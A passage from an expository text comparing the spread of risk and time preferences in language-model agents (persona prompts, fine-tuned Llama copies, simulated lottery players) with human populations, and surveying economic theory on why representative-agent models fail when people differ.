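| "Neutral" copies | weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | about 0.20 |
| "Risky" copies | lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 | about 0.20 |
| People | none | 0.74 | 0.33 |

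The standard deviations for the three personas can be calculated from the published confidence intervals. They are close to or somewhat above the standard deviation for copies without a persona, so the personas mostly shifted each group as a whole and added little variety within it.

In the main experiment, 400 agents had a risky persona, 200 a neutral one and 200 an averse one. The standard deviation of $\theta$ across all 800 was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for people under the same fitted model, and 29% of the agents reached the highest value of $\theta$ that the fitting allowed, compared with 5% of people. The agents also clustered by persona, with gaps between the groups. When they foraged alone, the three groups had average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2. A location of 5.8 was more than two standard deviations from both the neutral and risky averages, but well within one standard deviation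 of the human average. A designer could fill these gaps with more finely graded personas and adjust their proportions until the spread matched the human one, but the match would come from the designer's data about people, not from the model.

### Simulated lottery players in four cities

Another approach is to describe real people to a model and have it infer how they differ. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used lottery choices by 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and had the models make the same choices in that person's place. The table shows the average CRRA coefficients.

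| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The simulated players were more risk averse than the real ones in every case except o1-mini in Hong Kong. The error can be large enough to change a player's choice. One lottery in Sydney paid 20 or 0.5 at even odds. Someone with the average human risk-aversion coefficient would value it at about 7.3 and take it over a sure 6. Someone with GPT-4o's coefficient would value it at about 1.7 and refuse it even for a sure 4.

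Song and colleagues also found that the distributions of simulated coefficients had similar shapes in all four cities, while the human distributions varied. They conclude that the models apply a generic attitude to risk. The averages fit this conclusion less well, because GPT-4o's averages ranked the four cities in the same order as the human averages. But the lotteries differed between cities, and that alone could have produced some of the order.

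The study provides little evidence about differences between individuals. Its statistical model makes each person's coefficient depend only on age, gender, education and income, so two people who match on all four get the same coefficient. Song and colleagues also ran each simulated choice three times and kept the majority answer, which removes some of the randomness. If a language model picks an option 70% of the time, that option is the majority answer in three runs 78% of the time.

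The language of the prompt also had a large effect. When Song and colleagues described the Nanjing participants in Chinese instead of English and kept the lotteries the same, GPT-4o's average coefficient rose from 0.36 to 0.95. In all four comparisons, Chinese prompts moved the average further from the human average, although most of the human data came from surveys in Chinese.

### The human distribution or only its average

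A population of personas might vary about as much as people do in total, but with too much of the variation tied to the attributes in the persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey, and compared the personas' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The attributes in the persona accounted for 19% of the variance in the real respondents' answers. The same attributes produced variance equal to 62% of the human total in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's.

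Dividing these figures by the share of each model's own variance that the persona explains gives a total variance of roughly 89% of the human variance for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5-mini. Gemini's population would look almost as varied as the real one, but its differences between kinds of people are too large and its differences among people of the same kind are too small. Random sampling does not restore the missing variation, since running the same persona again added only 12% of the variance that the attributes leave unexplained in people.

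Whether the total variation is too small depends on the task. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that the standard deviation of models' answers to a typical question was 0.49 to 0.63 times the human one in three datasets, but 0.99 times in a fourth, a survey of American voters. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the usual pattern an "average persona" and gives an example in which GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. In the shopping tasks of *Beyond Averages* (2026), several models correctly identified which combinations of brand and promotion were more attractive, but their answers varied far less than people's. However, *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that two models, Phi and Qwen, matched or exceeded human diversity in ratings of friendly feelings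 when given Mexican or Chilean personas.

More detailed personas help only a little. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of design preferences, detailed personas led to much the same choices as featureless ones. Ahn and colleagues found some improvement when they measured how well a model predicted each person's departure from the average answer to a question. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in these departures with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts, and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. Human inconsistency is not the main obstacle, since 61% of the variance in people's departures from the average was stable in a related dataset where they answered the same questions twice.

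Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, can widen the distribution of predictions without making predictions for individuals more accurate. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting how a given person's answer to a question would differ from the average. This is possible because, as Ahn and colleagues explain, swapping the simulated people's predictions for a question leaves the distribution unchanged but gives each prediction to the wrong person. This may not matter to someone who wants a varied population rather than copies of specific people. It matters more if the swap breaks up combinations of traits, such as patience and saving.

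### Training copies towards different risk attitudes

Fine-tuning can also give copies of a model specific preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose original risk-aversion coefficient $\beta$ was 0.0091, one toward a $\beta$ of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and the other toward 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios in the training set, they calculated the log-odds of an agent with the target $\beta$ choosing A over B, and adjusted the weights to bring the model's log-odds closer to that value. They also penalised habits such as favouring one letter.

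On portfolio pairs that the copies had not seen in training, the estimated coefficients were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The first is 13% below its target and the second 1.3% above. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the standard errors they print, the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. The errors are real but trivial in practice, since each changes the value of a portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40% by about a tenth of a percentage point of return or less.

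The two copies now make very different choices. Given a choice between that portfolio and one with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, the nearly risk-neutral copy should take the riskier one more than 99% of the time, and the other copy about 28% of the time. Training took less than an hour for one copy and two and a half hours for the other, so a developer could produce a range of risk attitudes this way. These results cover only two targets in one kind of portfolio question, so they don't show how far the new attitudes extend. Rewording the question had nearly eliminated the original model's risk aversion, so the fine-tuned copies should also be tested on reworded questions and on choices that don't involve portfolios.

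### Different utility functions or different inputs

Fine-tuned copies have different weights, so it is natural to say they have different utility functions. Copies that differ only in their prompts are a less clear case. If $u(x,p)$ is the utility that the model's choices imply for option $x$ under prompt $p$, these copies share $u$ and differ only in $p$.

Copies of one model with different prompts arguably share a utility function. A prompt may be a temporary state like the hunger of Caraco's juncos, which changed their attitude to risk but not necessarily their utility function. If two copies exchange prompts, they also exchange attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster similarly distinguish prompts, which affect behaviour only while they remain in the model's context, from fine-tuning, which changes the weights that generate the choice. A persona may also work as an instruction. A fund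 manager who buys bonds for cautious clients and shares for bold ones has not changed her own attitude to risk, and copies with different personas may likewise share a disposition to follow the prompt.

On the opposite view, the agent is the model together with its prompt. Agents with different personas then have different utility functions, because a utility function only has to represent choices. Okada's risky and neutral agents faced the same rewards and predators but chose differently in a game that their personas never mentioned. Unlike hunger, which changes what a seed is worth to a bird's survival, a persona does not change what a point is worth in the game. If every cause of a difference counted as an input, people would not differ in their utility functions either, since two people could be described as one function with different genes and upbringings. Stigler and Becker's consumption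 capital can be treated as an input in the same way, and so can even a model's weights, since the network design is fixed.

Whether prompts create preference heterogeneity also depends on how long they last. If an agent keeps the same persona for as long as it operates, its choices follow a stable pattern, which someone predicting its next investment can treat as its utility function. A persona that any user can overwrite is more like a temporary circumstance. Someone predicting how the agents would respond to new instructions needs the shared function $u(x,p)$, because copies are likely to respond to the same wording in the same way. All 100 agents given one of the two plainly cautious personas stayed at location 1 throughout the game, whereas 100 people given the same advice would probably have spread out.

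## What goes wrong in models that assume identical agents

Economists, game theorists and people who build simulations often give every agent the same utility function, or replace a whole population with a representative agent, a single imagined agent whose choices stand for everyone's. Real people vary widely in their attitudes to risk and delay. A model that ignores this variation can still predict totals correctly if the differences cancel out, but often they don't, and the population as a whole then behaves unlike any of its members.

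### When one agent can stand for many

Suppose an economist wants to predict a country's total spending on food from prices and total income. This works only if it makes no difference who has the income. W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that each person's spending must then take the form

$$x_i=a_i(p)+b(p)\,y_i$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s spending on food, $y_i$ is the person's income and $p$ stands for prices. The starting level $a_i$ can differ between people, but everyone must spend the same fraction $b$ of an extra dollar. If $b$ is 0.2 for everybody, moving \$100 from a rich person to a poor one leaves total spending on food unchanged. If the rich person spends 10 cents of an extra dollar on food and the poor person 30 cents, the same transfer raises the total by \$20.

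Identical utility functions don't guarantee that Gorman's condition holds. If everyone spends their first \$1,000 a month on food and everything above that on other things, two people with \$1,500 each spend \$2,000 on food between them. If one has \$500 and the other \$2,500, they spend only \$1,500 on food, although their total income and their utility functions are the same. Nor does the condition require identical utility functions, since $a_i$ can vary between people. According to *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018), it requires either that an extra dollar has the same value to people at every income, or that people have the same preferences and divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are.

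Kirman's *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992) concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". Kirman starts from theorems that Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved in the 1970s. If every individual chooses sensibly, total demand has no jumps, fits the overall budget and depends only on relative prices, but otherwise it can take almost any shape. An economy may then have several equilibria, and an economist can't say which of them a new tax would lead to. Kirman and Koch found in 1986 that total demand can still take almost any shape even when people have identical preferences and almost identical incomes.

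Even a representative agent that matches total demand today can predict demand wrongly after a change in policy, because policies affect people unequally. Kirman's example is a limit on borrowing to buy shares, which constrains only some investors. An economist who fitted a representative investor before the limit took effect would wrongly predict its effect on share prices.

A representative agent's preferences can also be a poor guide to the welfare of the people it represents. Kirman describes an example by Jerison (1984) in which two people have fixed shares of total income, and the representative agent's purchases always equal their combined purchases. Yet both people prefer one of two situations when the representative prefers the other. This can happen because the representative's preferences are fitted to total purchases, which don't show how much each person gets.

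Economists may also reject a good theory of individual behaviour because a model with a representative agent doesn't fit the data. National consumption responds less to changes in income than one standard theory predicts for a single consumer. Some economists tried to make the theory fit by giving that consumer very long horizons or complicated forecasts. According to Kirman, Clarida (1991) reproduced the weaker response with consumers who each followed the standard theory and differed only in age.

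In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built an artificial economy of varied households, so they knew what produced its aggregate data. A single household could account for that data only if its utility function was unstable or had the wrong curvature. They attribute this failure to incomplete capital markets and to people usually being unable to choose to work a little more or less, so it doesn't depend on differences in taste.

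Kirman also sees benefits in diversity. If everyone stops buying a product when its price reaches \$10, demand collapses at that price, but if people have different limits, demand falls smoothly as the price rises. He reports Grandmont's result that sufficiently varied preferences give an economy a single stable equilibrium, even if the agents do no more than stay within their budgets. Diversity here produces the orderly aggregate behavior that economists had hoped to get from a representative agent.

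### Two investors with different attitudes to risk

Take two investors with equal wealth and CRRA coefficients of 1 and 4. A common approximation for an investor who looks only a short time ahead gives the best fraction of wealth to hold in stocks as

$$\frac{m}{\rho v}$$

where $m$ is the average return on stocks above that of a safe asset, $v$ is the variance of the return and $\rho$ is the CRRA coefficient. If $m$ is 6.4% and the standard deviation is 20%, the bolder investor holds 160% of her wealth in stocks, borrowing the extra 60% from the more cautious one, who holds 40%. Together they hold stocks worth exactly their total wealth.

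A single investor would do the same with a coefficient of 1.6. The average of the two coefficients is 2.5, and an investor with that coefficient would put only 64% of her wealth into stocks. In general, if investor $i$ has a share $s_i$ of total wealth, the market's coefficient is

$$R=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i/\rho_i}$$

*The Behavior of Savings and Asset Prices* (Tran and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes this as an average in which each investor's weight is proportional to her risk tolerance. Here the weights are 0.8 for the bolder investor and 0.2 for the other, so the average is $0.8\times1+0.2\times4=1.6$. The bolder investor has more weight because she holds four times as much stock.

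| Bolder investor's share of wealth | Market's coefficient | Extra return that stocks must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.4% |
| 80% | 1.18 | 4.7% |

These shares change with the market. If stocks rise by 25% before anyone trades, the bolder investor's wealth grows by 40% and the cautious investor's by 10%. The bolder investor then holds 56% of the total wealth, and the market's coefficient falls to about 1.5. If stocks fall by 25%, the bolder investor's share drops to 40% and the coefficient rises to about 1.8. An economist who fitted a representative investor would conclude that investors become less risk-averse when stocks rise and more risk-averse when they fall, although neither investor's utility function has changed.

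The two averages also differ greatly in realistic populations. In one of the surveys that Tran and Zeckhauser list, Americans' average coefficient is 8.2, with a standard deviation of 6.8. If the coefficients are lognormally distributed and unrelated to wealth, the market's coefficient would be about 4.9. Errors in people's answers probably inflate the standard deviation, which would make the true gap smaller.

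Tran and Zeckhauser also found that a fitted representative agent's traits can lie outside the range of traits in the population. People save partly as a precaution against bad times. In a varied population, each person's position relative to others is also uncertain, and the market's precautionary motive can be stronger than that of its most prudent member. An economist who attributed that motive to individuals would then overstate it for every one of them.

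Two people who share their consumption combine their attitudes to risk differently from two people who trade with each other. *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption*, a 2026 paper, analyses couples who balance the extra return that each spouse requires for taking a little more risk. Such a couple's risk-aversion coefficient is close to the simple average of the spouses' coefficients, so spouses with coefficients of 1 and 4 would act roughly like one person with 2.5. The approximation is better when the spouses are more alike.

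The rule for combining preferences makes a difference too. Jackson and Yariv consider a group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' CRRA utilities from a shared amount $x$. With equal weights and coefficients of 1 and 4, the group's coefficient is

$$\frac{x^{-1}+4x^{-4}}{x^{-1}+x^{-4}}$$

which is about 3.7 when $x$ is 0.5, 2.5 when it is 1 and 1.3 when it is 2. The group therefore doesn't have constant relative risk aversion, although both its members do. Jackson and Yariv prove that when people consume separately, a representative with the same kind of utility function as the population exists only if utility is linear in consumption, which rules out risk aversion altogether. Their definition is demanding, because the representative's utility has to match the population's average utility for every way of dividing the goods. A market produces only some of those divisions, which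 is why one coefficient can describe the two investors at a given moment, though not for long.

### A group that seems to grow more patient

Differences in patience cause problems for models that assume identical agents, even when there is no risk. Suppose the patient half of a group values a benefit one period away at 90% of its immediate value, and the other half values it at 50% (discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per period).

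| Periods ahead | Patient members | Impatient members | Average | Factor for the latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.90 |

Each member's discount rate is constant over time, but the group's rate falls from 30% for the next period to about 10% for the tenth. The impatient members give almost no weight to anything several periods away, so nearly all the group's weight on those later periods comes from the patient members.

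This changes the group's decisions. Suppose the group must choose between 10 units of benefit for everyone now and 14 in the next period. Waiting is worth $14\times0.70=9.8$, so the group takes the 10. If both options are one period further off, the 10 is worth 7 today and the 14 is worth 7.42, so the group plans to wait. When the time comes, it compares 10 with 9.8 and takes the 10 after all. No individual member changes their mind this way, because the patient members always prefer to wait and the impatient ones always prefer the 10.

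Psychologists call this pattern present bias when they see it in an individual. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 2015, show that a group which adds up its members' utilities must be present-biased whenever their discount factors differ. If discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on a benefit $t$ periods away is

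$$\int_0^1\delta^t\,d\delta=\frac{1}{1+t}$$

which is hyperbolic discounting, a standard description of inconsistent individuals. An economist who estimated one discount curve from a group's pooled choices could therefore diagnose a weakness of will that none of its members has.

Changing the method of combining preferences doesn't solve the problem. According to the published version of *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015), any method that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one member must be inconsistent over time. The theorem assumes that the group judges each delay in the same way whenever it decides, so a group could keep to its plan by remembering its earlier weights. After one period in the example, it would give the patient members a weight of 0.9 and the impatient ones 0.5, and waiting for 14 units would again beat taking 10 at once. But the impatient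 members would have less say with each period, and might reasonably object.

People who decide for others show the same bias. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked participants to choose payments for groups whose members discounted the future differently. Three-quarters of these "social planners" were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. About a third acted as if they added up the members' payoffs, while the rest also cared about how equal the payoffs were.

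### Whether markets leave only one type

One defence of the representative agent is that markets may eventually make it accurate. If investors of one type keep gaining wealth at the expense of the others, prices will come to depend only on that type. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces the idea to economists such as Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that firms which happen to maximise profits will prosper while others lose resources.

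Patience gives the argument its clearest support. Robert Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households*, considered households that earn wages, can save but not borrow, and differ in how much they discount the future. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital. A household keeps its savings steady only if its discount factor $\delta$ and the interest rate $r$ satisfy

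$$\delta(1+r)=1$$

If the most patient household has a discount factor of 0.95, the interest rate settles at about 5.3%. A household with a factor of 0.9 would need a rate of 11.1% to keep its savings, so it spends them and then lives on its wages.

A model with a representative agent whose discount factor is 0.95 would predict Becker's interest rate correctly. It would predict the effect of a tax rebate poorly, because the market has redistributed wealth without removing anyone from the population. Households that have no savings and want to borrow but can't would spend most of the rebate at once, while the patient household would save most of it.

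For investors who can trade claims on every possible event, beliefs matter as well as patience. Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out which investors survive in such markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give the condition for the simplest case, in which each period's event is an independent draw. Every investor has a survival index

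$$S_i=\ln\delta_i-\sum_z \pi_z\ln\frac{\pi_z}{\pi_{i,z}}$$

where $\pi_z$ is the true probability of event $z$ and $\pi_{i,z}$ is the probability that investor $i$ gives it. The sum is zero for someone with correct beliefs and grows as the beliefs get worse. If the economy's total output stays within fixed limits, any investor whose index is below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing.

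Consider two investors who bet on a fair coin. The first has a discount factor of 0.96 and knows the coin is fair, which gives an index of −0.041. The second has a discount factor of 0.99 but thinks heads has a 60% chance, which gives −0.030. The second investor survives because her patience more than makes up for her error, and the market eventually prices heads as if its probability were 60%.

The index doesn't contain risk aversion. If two investors have the same beliefs and discount factor, trade keeps the ratio of their marginal utilities constant for ever:

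$$\frac{u_1'(c_1)}{u_2'(c_2)}=\text{constant}$$

When total output is constant, each investor's consumption is also constant. An investor with a CRRA coefficient of 1 and one with a coefficient of 4 can then share a market indefinitely without either gaining on the other. Market selection would then preserve a range of risk attitudes, so it can't justify assuming that all investors have the same one.

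Blume and Easley had reached a different conclusion in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), where all investors saved the same fraction of their wealth. Investors with logarithmic utility did best because it maximises the long-run growth rate, which is also why it is best for a uniform lineage facing aggregate risk. This advantage disappears when investors also choose how much to save. Their later results assume complete markets. If investors can't insure against some events, the shape of their utility functions can affect who survives.

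The risk-aversion coefficient also matters in a growing economy. Suppose the investors with coefficients of 1 and 4 each start by consuming one unit. Because the ratio of their marginal utilities is constant, $c_1=c_2^4$. When total consumption has grown from 2 units to 10, which takes about 81 years at 2% a year, the investor with a coefficient of 4 consumes 1.7 units, or 17% of the total. This happens because the coefficient in CRRA utility also sets how much someone wants to keep consumption level over time, not because of caution about risk. The investor with a coefficient of 4 therefore consumes more early on, while the economy is small, and less later.

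Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, includes risk aversion in the survival index and finds that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with badly mistaken beliefs to dominate the market. Yan's calibrations also show that selection against mistaken investors is "excessively slow". A calculation with Blume and Easley's index illustrates the speed for two investors with logarithmic utility and equal patience. If one believes that a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads, her wealth relative to the other's typically halves every 34 periods. If she believes the chance is 52%, halving takes 866 periods. With one bet a year, that is far longer than any investor lives, and each generation brings new investors with their own preferences and beliefs.

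### Games in which players' payoffs vary

Game theorists often assume identical players, which makes it hard to explain why the players would randomise in the way an equilibrium requires. In the earlier hawk-dove game, for example, every animal does equally well playing hawk or dove at the equilibrium of two-thirds hawks, so it has no reason to choose either with any particular probability.

John Harsanyi solved the puzzle in *Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (1973) by giving each player slightly different payoffs that only it knows. Suppose an animal gets an extra $\varepsilon t$ from playing hawk, where $t$ varies evenly across the population from −1 to 1. If a share $h$ of the others play hawk, the animal should do so when

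$$4-5h+\varepsilon t>2-2h$$

The share that plays hawk then settles at

$$h=\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}$$

The share of animals that fight is 62.5% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, 65.6% when it is 0.1, and 66.6% when it is 0.01. As the differences between animals shrink, the share approaches two-thirds. Identical animals would have to randomise to reach that share, but here those with a taste for fighting always fight, the others always give way, and nearly all of them strictly prefer what they do. Harsanyi proved that the mixed equilibria of almost all games can arise in this way, a result economists call purification.

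Purification shows that small differences in taste barely change the overall mix of actions, so a model with identical players can still approximate that mix. It is less reliable for predicting individuals. If an animal's $t$ lasts, a neighbour that has seen it fight once knows that it will fight again, and should give way. Among identical randomisers, past behaviour doesn't help predict the next encounter. A model with identical players therefore works better for strangers who meet once than for neighbours who meet every day. If $t$ changes from one encounter to the next, as in a random utility model, past behaviour is uninformative in the varied population as well.

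Ely and Sandholm extended the analysis from equilibrium to change over time in *Evolution in Bayesian Games I* (2005). The agents in their model keep their own payoffs and gradually switch to whatever is best for them given what the population is doing. If $F(h)$ is the share of agents who would prefer hawk when a share $h$ plays it, the overall mix changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=F(h)-h$$

with $t$ now standing for time. A modeller can follow the mix with this one equation, without recording which agents play what. A population of identical agents whose tastes fluctuate at random would have the same $F$ and follow the same path, so data on the overall mix can't show whether the agents differ.

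Diversity has a larger effect in games where agents want to match one another. Suppose people choose between two messaging apps, and a share $a$ of them uses the first. A person prefers that app if $2a-1+\varepsilon t$ is positive, where the first part is the advantage of having more contacts there and $t$ is again an individual taste spread from −1 to 1. If tastes are identical ($\varepsilon=0$), whichever app starts with more than half the users ends up with all of them. The same is true when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. When it is 2, the equation becomes

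$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\tfrac12\left(a-\tfrac12\right)$$

and an app that starts with 90% of users gradually falls back to 50%. A regulator who relied on the model with identical users would expect a permanent monopoly in a market that was going to divide evenly.

### Simulated societies with too little variety

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate the members of a society. Agents that are copies of one model usually vary less than the people they represent, and some outcomes depend more on that variation than on the average.

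Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), for example, assumes that each person joins a protest or adopts a new habit once a certain share of the population already has. Suppose these thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About 5% of people have thresholds below zero and start on their own. They bring in others, raising the total to 9%, then 14%, 23%, 46% and 92%, and soon everyone has joined.

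If the simulated agents had the right average but only 0.63 times the human spread, as in one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of their thresholds would be about 9.5 points. Only 0.4% of the agents would start on their own, and the movement would stop at about 0.5% of the population. The simulation would predict almost no change where the real society changed completely. A researcher who checked only the agents' average answer would miss this error.

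Prices chosen from simulated demand are less sensitive to errors in how much agents differ. If people will pay \$10 on average for a product, with a standard deviation of \$3, a seller earns the most revenue by charging about \$7.70. A seller using simulated agents with half that spread would charge about \$8.00, which earns nearly as much because revenue changes little near its peak. But the simulation would predict that 90% of people buy at that price, when about 75% would, so the seller could be left with a lot of unsold stock.

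Personas can restore most of the overall spread in agents' answers and still distort the simulated society, because too much of that spread depends on the facts in the persona. Suchecki and Florès found this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If those facts divided a population into two equal groups, with normally distributed answers in each, the shares of the spread they measured would put about 17% of the lower-scoring group above the other group's average among real people, but only about 0.1% among simulated people. A researcher who used these agents to study political persuasion would find two hostile camps with hardly anyone in between, and might conclude that compromise was hopeless.

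Other simulations, such as Okada and colleagues' study of compromise, produce nothing of interest unless the agents disagree. Kirman similarly points out that representative-agent models of the economy often have no trade. In a simulated stock market, investors that are copies of one model, with the same holdings and information, would trade only because their answers vary randomly.

Adding more agents doesn't help if they share the same mistakes. Suppose each agent's answer differs from a real person's by some error, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of $r$. If each error has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the average error of $n$ agents has a variance of

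$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Copies of one model are likely to have correlated errors, because an odd reaction to the wording of a question affects all of them. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is only 0.05, the average of 1,000 agents is no more accurate than the average of about 20 agents with independent errors. A researcher who treats these 1,000 agents as independent respondents will report margins of error about seven times too narrow.

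### When assuming identical agents does little harm

A rough rule for the size of the mistake comes from the curvature of the agents' response. Let $f(\theta)$ be what an agent with trait $\theta$ does, such as how much stock it buys, and let $\bar\theta$ be the average trait. For a smooth response and modest differences,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta)]\approx f(\bar\theta)+\tfrac12 f''(\bar\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

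A model with identical average agents leaves out the last term. This term is zero when the response is a straight line. Otherwise it depends on the variance, so halving the differences between agents cuts the error to about a quarter. For example, investors with coefficients of 1 and 4 give the market a coefficient of 1.6 instead of the average of 2.5, but investors with coefficients of 2.4 and 2.6 give it 2.496. The rule fails for abrupt responses, such as when people join a protest once it reaches a certain size.

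Ignoring large differences in risk aversion can also be harmless when individual risks cancel out across the population. Blume and Easley prove that when total output is constant and everyone has the same beliefs, the relative price of a claim that pays out in some event equals the probability of the event, whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. House-fire insurance comes close to meeting these conditions. If 100,000 similar households each face a 1% chance of fire a year, and the fires are independent, about 1,000 houses will burn every year, and competing insurers can offer cover for little more than 1% of a house's value. The price will be much the same whether the households have risk-aversion coefficients of 1, 4 or a mixture of the two, because the risk is idiosyncratic. Insurance against a stock-market crash covers an aggregate risk, so somebody has to bear the loss, and its price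 depends on how much risk the boldest investors will tolerate and how much of the wealth they own.
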